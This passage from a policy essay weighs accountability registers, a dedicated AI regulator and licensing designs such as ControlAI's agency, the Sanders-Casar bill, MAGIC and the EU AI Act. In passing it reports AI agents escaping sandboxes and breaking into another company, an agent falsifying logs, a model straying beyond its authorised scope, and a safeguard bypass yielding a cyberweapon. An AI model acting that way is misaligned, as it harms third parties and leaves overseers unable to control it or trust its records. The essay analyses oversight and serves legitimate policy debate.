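Staff have to record everything except the outcome before anyone acts on the decision. If they write down an objection afterwards, the record shows that someone heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision. An early record also protects the owner of a reasonable decision that turns out badly, because reviewers can see what she knew at the time. People who reconstruct a decision after an accident tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were, or to forget them.

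Agents complicate accountability because a person may give an instruction once and the agent may act on it for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose a register that lists each agent with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but they call the figure rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. The agent must not write its own entries because it could falsify them, as happened with the logs in July.

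People must recognise a decision as consequential before they record it, which is a difficulty for the whole scheme. OpenAI's responders thought on 27 June that the run could safely continue, and Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low". Rosenbacke and colleagues would have people record decisions about which incidents count as minor, which would cover both cases but create a great deal of paperwork.

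Naming people as accountable may also lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Suppose an alert has one chance in a thousand of being a real attack, which would cost $50 million in total, while pausing the run costs $200,000. Continuing is the better decision because its expected cost is only $50,000. But an engineer who would lose her job for missing an attack, and face no penalty for a needless pause, will pause the run.

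Rosenbacke and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose that reviewers judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out, but admit that this only reduces the problem. In a hacking test, some bias towards pausing seems welcome, since most other pressures favour carrying on. It would be worse if managers protected themselves by discouraging staff from raising concerns, which they might do because a record without warnings is the easiest to defend.

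The other danger is that companies use the named person as a scapegoat. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* already advises organisations to appoint a named executive accountable for AI risks. One executive cannot follow every decision in a large company, so she could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. Rosenbacke and colleagues require the owner of each decision to be senior and to have real authority over it, and they insist that one person must not take the blame for the failure of a whole institution.

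Companies will be tempted to ignore those conditions, since a junior employee is easier to sacrifice. A forum can check whether the conditions were met by asking whether the person who signed could have refused, and what would have happened to her if she had. If she had no real power to refuse, the forum should question whoever gave her the form to sign.

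## The argument for a dedicated regulator

A parliamentary committee can ask who signed a decision, but only after the harm has happened, and in OpenAI's case only because the company reported itself. Some people therefore want a dedicated regulator, a public body with a mandate for advanced AI specifically, which could investigate earlier and order a company to stop.

Korinek made an early case for one in his 2021 Brookings article, where he proposed a US federal agency called the AI Control Council. ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes a more urgent case. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief with separate American and British versions, it proposes turning the government institutes that now test AI models into regulators that license developers. Combined, the argument runs like this:

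1. Advanced AI may escape human control and cause severe harm, some of it irreversible.
2. Developers will not secure enough control alone, because their rivals carry on when they stop and outsiders bear part of the harm.
3. Voluntary commitments, courts and existing agencies do not fill the gap.
4. A specialised public body with the power to stop AI systems would do better.
5. Governments should therefore create one.

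The evidence is most direct for premises 2 and 3, because anyone can observe how companies behave and what existing law allows. Premise 1 is partly a forecast of something that has never happened. Premise 4 compares existing arrangements with a body that does not exist, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The conclusion also requires a value judgement missing from the list, that the extra safety is worth what would be given up for it.

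Suppose that a catastrophic loss of control would do $10 trillion of damage, that a regulator would prevent one such event in ten, and that it would cost the economy $5 billion in delays and paperwork. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, the regulator saves

0.01 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

on average, twice what it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only $1 billion and isn't worth having. These figures are invented, and people who agreed on them could still disagree about the regulator. Some would pay far more than the average loss to avoid anything irreversible, while others would give more weight to the patients who wait longer for a new treatment. No experiment can settle that, and no one has an agreed price for human extinction.

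### Premise 1: how large is the risk?

ControlAI supports the first premise mainly with testimony. Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their warnings show that informed people take the danger seriously, but not how likely extinction is. The company heads' testimony is also open to challenge. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, President Trump does not share the fear of losing control and maintains that nobody can slow the technology down.

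The premise only requires that AI *may* escape control, which became much easier to defend in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into another company. However, people could repair the damage, so the incident is weak evidence that a loss of control would be irreparable.

Korinek's argument rests on a weaker premise, that AI can cause irreversible harm. His example is a social network that helps to provoke a riot in which people die, since correcting the algorithm afterwards does not bring them back. Accepting this does not require believing in superintelligence. But the premise also supports a regulator with weaker powers. It can justify the impact assessments and audits that Korinek wants, but not ControlAI's proposed ban on any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, which makes sense only if the extinction warnings are roughly right.

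### Premise 2: would developers secure control by themselves?

Korinek argues that markets push companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else people value. Even a well-meaning company may find that it cannot afford to be careful if its competitors are not.

Suppose a developer finds a fault in a new model. Pausing to fix it would cost $1 billion if rivals carry on and take its customers, but only $0.2 billion if they pause too. Releasing the model unfixed has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, an average loss of $2 billion. The company would bear a quarter of that loss, and people outside it the rest.

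| Situation | Cost of pausing | Company's expected loss if it releases | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Release |
| Rivals pause too | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Pause |
| Rivals carry on, but the company pays for all the harm | $1 billion | $2 billion | Pause |

In the first row, the company releases a model that is expected to do strangers $1.5 billion of harm. It would pause if a regulator ordered every developer to stop (second row) or if the law made it pay for all the harm (third row).

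Companies did pause in 2026 without a regulator ordering them to, which counts against this premise. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported in August. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. These decisions presumably cost a lot of money. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive, because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public.

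Developers do sometimes put control first, but a weaker version of the premise holds, which is that nobody can rely on them to do so. OpenAI's training pause came after its agents had attacked another company, and each developer decided for itself what counted as a reason to stop and when it was safe to resume. A weaker competitor with more to lose from a delay might have decided differently, and outsiders might never have learned that it had faced the choice.

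Some developers accept the premise. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to keep people in control. They may be sincere, or they may want rules that their smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

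### Premise 3: promises, sector regulators and the courts

ControlAI points out that the promises governments have obtained from AI companies at successive international summits all remain voluntary. The latest American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this corporate "self-policing". According to iDNES.cz, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027. These are useful steps, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

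Existing agencies are a more serious alternative. A bank supervisor already understands banks, and a medicines agency understands clinical trials, so each could deal with AI in its own field. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that people who favor regulating how AI is used want to spare developers burdensome licensing and leave them free to experiment. For the most advanced AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop it rather than particular models or uses.

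Korinek would leave existing agencies in charge wherever they have authority. If a driverless car crashed, the road safety agency would investigate and his proposed council would only lend it expertise. The council would step in when a harm is new, such as a recommendation system's effect on teenagers' mental health, or when it falls between agencies' areas of authority. In his example of the second case, a social network shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to lower their mood, then profits when share prices fall. If the rules on market manipulation do not cover this, the council and the securities regulator would investigate together.

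The July incident fits Korinek's account of the gaps better than his own examples do. OpenAI was testing its own agents internally. The test involved no car, patient or bank customer, so no sector regulator had an obvious reason to be watching.

Liability law could in principle cover such cases, because it doesn't matter to a victim which sector the harm came from. Jay Clayton, who heads the federal AI task force that Trump set up in October, says an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse its maker. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

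For a harm like the Hugging Face break-in, liability may be nearly as good as a regulator, because the victim is identifiable, the damage is modest and the company can pay. It is much weaker for larger harms. If a company worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can pay at most a quarter of the bill, which puts it back in the first row of the table. Victims also have to find out who harmed them, and some harms are beyond a court's power to undo. Korinek's complaint that existing law concentrates on solutions after the fact is therefore strongest for the harms that matter most in premise 1.

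### The US administration's position

In its stated policy, the Trump administration rejects the argument's conclusion. The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In section 1 he attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". He accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, but wants to address them by working with companies.

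Under Section 3, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

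That clause says only that section 3 does not create a licensing power. Section 5 leaves intact whatever authority agencies already have by law, and a president cannot use an executive order to stop Congress from passing a licensing act. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that others had wanted the 30-day review to be mandatory.

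The voluntary approach can start without legislation, and companies may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also concentrates on cyberattacks, so a model that is poor at hacking but likely to escape control in another way might not qualify for review.

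Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed how much power it already had. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The department had most likely relied on export-control law, which no government official had used to control access to an AI model before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that this raised doubts about whether the law extends that far.

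The two sides disagreed about the facts. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and users could also find with rival models. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites an Axios source who said that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had completed testing with the government before the release.

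The shutdown lasted 19 days. An existing American agency imposed it in an afternoon, so premise 3 is wrong if it means that no such agency can stop a model. The government lacked a published standard for deciding when to do so. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She adds that secrecy isn't essential even for security reviews. Export-control officials have long published the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

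The administration has since moved further towards discretion. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August and kept the text secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) observed that the public still did not know in October which models the framework covered.

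People who otherwise disagree about regulation dislike this arrangement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, states its view in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's rules, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. If they are right, Americans already bear much of the burden of licensing without the published rules that would make it predictable.

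### Premise 4: would a public body do better?

Korinek observes that the United States has often created agencies for new hazards, including the Federal Aviation Administration for flying and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nuclear power. Creating one for AI would therefore be normal, though it would not necessarily work.

His council would work on both direct and social control. It would fund research on direct control, because the most powerful computers and most of the researchers are inside private companies, which have too little reason to pay for work that benefits everyone. To secure social control, it would

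- decide which systems to cover, for example by their computing power or the number of people they reach,
- require companies to assess their systems' effects, and check the results with its own audits and experiments,
- order changes where it finds a danger, and
- publish the lessons for the public and other developers.

The assessments would vary by system. The developer of a biomedical tool might have to examine whether someone could use it to design a pathogen, while the developer of a language model might have to study how it could manipulate consumers.

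A dedicated regulator would need AI specialists, who are scarce and earn far more at companies than in government. Korinek hopes the importance of the work would attract them anyway. That seems optimistic as a general staffing policy, but the regulator might not need many. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies developing the most advanced models and suggests that government assessors could therefore work faster than a new industry of private assessors.

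A regulator might also learn less than a research body does. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that UK AISI become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation. One plausible reason is that companies show researchers things they would hide from someone who can punish them. A government could have one body test AI systems and a separate regulator give orders, as long as the test results reached the regulator in time.

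A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information and sometimes for their next job. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it certified the 737 MAX.

ControlAI's American brief suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies, as the FDA does. This spares taxpayers, but if five companies paid equal fees, the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget if one of them moved abroad. Fees that Congress sets in law, with a reserve for lean years, would reduce this risk. Another worry is that large developers would welcome a licence because newcomers could not afford one. Korinek's council would choose which systems to cover, so it could reduce this problem by exempting smaller ones, although the large companies would then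 lobby over where to draw the line.

The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence for the objections that a regulator could be politicised and would concentrate power. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. A permanent regulator would give future governments more opportunities to single out a company. If every major release needed a licence, officials could punish a company that criticised the government by delaying its licence.

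For the United States, ControlAI proposes a commission with staggered terms, on which neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. That would help, but staggered terms protect commissioners only if the president cannot dismiss them at will, and the president would still choose the chair. For Britain, ControlAI proposes a regulator that it calls independent but places under a government department, which offers less protection. When Amodei called for a power to block models, he also asked for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

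The best reply is that governments already hold this power in a cruder form. A regulator bound by published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would be less dangerous than sudden orders sent by letter. This is persuasive only if the new law also limits the old powers. Otherwise an administration could use the regulator when it was convenient and export controls when it wasn't. People's preferences between risking abuse by the state and risking recklessness by a company also depend partly on their values, and someone who has lived under an oppressive government may reasonably judge these risks differently from someone who has not.

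A national regulator can stop only the developers within its reach. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that even a 30-day review gives China time to overtake the United States, leaving Americans exposed to foreign cyberattacks. Korinek disagrees in part, because he thinks clear rules can speed up progress by giving companies certainty and preventing a race to the bottom.

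The objection has force, but it succeeds only if regulation greatly increases foreign risk. Suppose that American developers create 70 units of risk and foreign ones 30, and that a regulator halves the American share to 35. The total falls from 100 to 65. Regulation would increase the total only if foreign risk rose from 30 to more than 65, for instance because less careful developers took the lead. That could happen if the rules delayed American developers for a long time, but a month's delay seems unlikely to cause it. A lead over China also would not prevent accidents inside American companies, like the one in July.

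Others would answer the objection with international institutions. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop AI above a certain level of computing power. World leaders could use the consortium to halt development quickly. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence in the United States and seek agreements to prevent its development elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Such agreements would answer the objection if China joined and inspectors could verify compliance. Until then, the case for a national regulator depends on the risk from domestic developers.

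The evidence therefore supports premise 4 only for some kinds of regulator. One with too few staff, close ties to industry and leaders whom the president can dismiss might do no better than the present arrangements, and could do worse by giving people false reassurance. A competent and reasonably independent regulator would probably do better, mainly because nobody else outside the companies has both the duty to scrutinize them and a lawful, predictable way to intervene.

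### Regulating AI is a different task from securing control

A competent regulator may still fail to secure human control over AI if its mandate is only to make and enforce rules. It could fulfil that mandate for years by collecting reports, fining companies that file them late and checking that products do not discriminate, even if people could not direct, limit or stop advanced AI systems in time. A mandate to secure human control would make the agency responsible for ensuring that they can.

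The Institute for Security and Technology found this problem in a proposed American framework. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose CAISI needs six weeks to test a model, can test two at once and has a six-week deadline. If four developers each submit a model in the same week, two of them can release their models untested without breaking any rule.

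Timing also limits what a regulator can do directly. Neither an official with a 30-day review nor one working office hours could have kept up with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. For the most part, a regulator can secure control over a running system only indirectly, by requiring the company to have staff who understand the alerts, can halt a run without asking a manager, and must report quickly to someone outside the company.

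Some bills now before Congress come closer to this. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost immediately, but would first have to learn of the emergency.

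ControlAI's proposed prohibitions address control more directly than most rules do. One would forbid AI systems to escape their designated environments, and OpenAI's agents would have broken it by May. But enforcing it would depend on someone detecting and reporting violations, and on 27 June the people best placed to report one were the on-call responders who let the run continue.

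## Designs for a public regulator

An outside body could have stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face only if it had known about an internal test and had the legal power to end it. Most existing AI law applies once a company offers a product to the public, which is too late for a case like this. The main proposals for a new regulator would begin oversight earlier, usually by requiring developers to get a licence.

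### How licensing works for drugs and reactors

A company may normally do anything the law does not forbid, and the state has to prove any violation. Where the law requires a licence, the activity is illegal until the regulator grants one. The company has to prove that it should receive the licence, and it must wait if the regulator does nothing.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory data and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands, so a dangerous drug tends to harm few people before someone notices. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it for a stated use, and the agency can later withdraw its approval.

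The FDA's leverage comes from what a drug company has already spent. After years of trials, the company can't legally sell its product in the world's largest medicines market without FDA approval, so it will give the agency almost any data requested.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervises plants after it licenses them. It stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, licenses the people who operate the reactors, and requires plants to report serious events within hours. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident and the equipment worked, but the commission did not trust the people in charge of it. Neither of the plant's two reactors ran again for about two years.

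Drug licensing is a poor model for AI for several reasons. A drug does nothing until someone takes it, whereas an AI agent can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. A regulator that only licenses sales would also have no power over a model the company never intends to sell, such as the research model behind most of the July attack. Developers also change their models all the time, whereas an approved drug stays the same. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, by which time an AI developer would probably have replaced the model. A drug trial also tests a definite claim, for instance that a pill lowers blood pressure more than a placebo, and nobody has an equally clear test of whether a general-purpose agent will stay under control.

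Nuclear licensing fits better because the danger comes from running the reactor. But reactors take years to build and stay in one place, and engineers can calculate most of the ways they might fail. A model is a set of files that someone can copy to another country in hours. However, the data centres that train the largest models are nearly as conspicuous as power stations, so most of the designs below use computing power to decide whom to regulate. Using computing power this way works better for training than for running a finished model, which takes far less of it.

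### ControlAI's licensing agency

In the American, British and general versions of its proposal, ControlAI would require three kinds of licence.

- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down.
- A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
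- A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic if the product added no significant new capabilities.

The American version also requires anyone seeking an application licence to declare the product's purpose and industry. Otherwise, a company could get a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then sell it for others.

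The training threshold is a total amount of computing and the compute threshold is a speed. A data centre running exactly at the compute threshold would take

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

to train a model that needed a training licence. ControlAI would therefore license data centres that are much too small to train such a model in a reasonable time. That makes sense if developers might split a large training run among many small data centres. But about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, reach the threshold, so a good many universities and ordinary companies would need a licence.

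Four prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Three would forbid AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving other AI systems. The fourth would forbid developers from building a system with worrying capabilities without a robust safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe. In the general version, ControlAI adds that a regulator could punish violations by revoking licences, deleting AI systems and pursuing criminal charges.

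Frontier models already write their own internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A regulator that strictly enforced the rule against AI improving AI would have to make the leading companies stop this immediately.

An AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The American version places the regulator outside the Commerce Department, but ControlAI accepts that Congress might prefer to leave it in Commerce or move it to another department. ControlAI advises against putting it in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

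None of the three versions includes a duty to report incidents or a route of appeal. A legislature could easily add both, and American courts can review most agency decisions anyway. The lack of a reporting duty is more serious, because a board needs to know that a system is misbehaving before it can decide to shut it down.

Neither country has adopted the proposal. ControlAI repeated the American version in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). In Britain, more than 100 members of the Commons and Lords support ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation, according to its *Campaign Statement*. The statement also says that ControlAI has presented the prime minister's office with a full draft bill, written with help from parliamentary lawyers.

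### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet department. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The bill permanently bans AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. The change is sensible, since some people would argue that existing models already do that.

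The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or release any they had not yet released. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

This gives even a president who dislikes regulation a reason to staff the department quickly, because the industry would be at a standstill until he did. But a dispute over a few appointments could also stop American AI development for years. Taken literally, the ban on modifying systems would prevent a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault, so a pause bill should make an exception for such repairs.

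After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also have to give the head of the department complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

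The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently.

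The bill would cover a system of any size if it had certain capabilities. Casar calls these "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Roll Call lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

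*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead includes breaking into secured systems and resisting shutdown among the bill's criteria for superintelligence itself. On that reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face might already be illegal, and the department would have to oversee their destruction. The sponsors' reading would let OpenAI keep them if it removed the dangerous ability.

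The department's main weakness is its lack of independence. American presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries whenever they like, and the secretary would adjust the computing threshold every year. Unless the law limited those adjustments, a secretary who opposed regulation could raise the threshold until it covered hardly any models. ControlAI's commission is better protected against this.

### A watchdog paid for by industry

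In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI watchdog that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. The United States already supervises stockbrokers in a similar way. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by fees and fines. FINRA inspects its members and can expel them, which generally puts them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

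An AI watchdog modeled on FINRA could pay higher salaries than a government agency can, which would help with the shortage of specialists. But FINRA can expel a firm because it supervises thousands of them. An AI watchdog with about five members could not easily do the same, so it would need a government willing to impose the harshest penalties. Membership would also have to be compulsory and cover internal models, or a company could leave when oversight became inconvenient.

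### An international monopoly: MAGIC

The most ambitious design, and one of the oldest, is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which *Taking control* proposed in 2023 as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Scientists from all the member countries would work together there on advanced AI safety.

MAGIC depends on two limits on computing power. Only the consortium could develop AI above the higher limit, the moratorium threshold. Companies could develop AI between that limit and the lower one, the danger threshold, if MAGIC or a regulator it had certified supervised them. Most AI would fall below the danger threshold and be unaffected.

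This would remove much of the competition that makes developers reluctant to pause. But MAGIC would then both develop the most dangerous systems and decide whether they are safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power while regulating it. Congress split the agency up in 1974, largely because critics thought that promoting the industry had weakened its regulation. MAGIC would need a separate inspectorate for the same reason.

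No government has set up anything like MAGIC, but the proposal is still useful for comparison because a national regulator could at best ask other countries to cooperate. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

### What Europe, Britain and the United States already have

The EU AI Act makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

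Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model and require its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission has to find any problems and act on them. Fines alone may not make companies careful. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined at most $600 million, which may be less than it would lose by holding back an important model for several months. The power to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people is a stronger threat.

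The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This spares laboratories needless paperwork, but it means the Act doesn't cover much of the activity that went wrong in 2026.

The UK AISI depends on developers to give it access to their models. Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI, and the institute cannot order a company to stop anything. ControlAI notes that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. That would not in itself give the institute the power to stop a system, since a statute can create a purely advisory body.

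CAISI, its American counterpart, is in much the same position. It has had agreements for early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar terms in May 2026 (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

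The strongest power an American agency has used to stop a model is still export control, through the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. By then, a legal technology firm had sued over the controls. Licensing laws should perhaps give customers some right to be heard too, since they can lose a service overnight for reasons unrelated to them.

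### The bills after the American midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the superintelligence ban, wants the ban at the top of the agenda on the first day. Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support it.

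The ban would also need a good deal of Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and AP expects Democrats to face a difficult fight. All the bills now pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

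The less sweeping bills have a better chance of passing. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would create no new agency. Developers would have to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models, according to Crowell & Moring. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power extends to internal use, it would cover a test like OpenAI's.

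Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. According to Lau and colleagues, who summarise a Politico report, her version would require more incident reporting, add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and leave stricter state laws in force.

Representative Ted Lieu plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and let Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill of this kind on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Varona, 2026), that bill would let Homeland Security act against systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm,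 much earlier than if it had to wait for an incident.

An older bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley comes closer to drug licensing. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run a testing programme. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rule. The senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, mandatory reporting of breaches and a ban on superintelligence. A dedicated regulator therefore has some support in the new Congress, but its supporters disagree on what kind of body it should be.

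### The designs compared

The table shows ControlAI's American version. The entries on funding for the Department and MAGIC assume the usual arrangements for bodies of their kind.

| | ControlAI's regulator | Department of AI | MAGIC | European Commission | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
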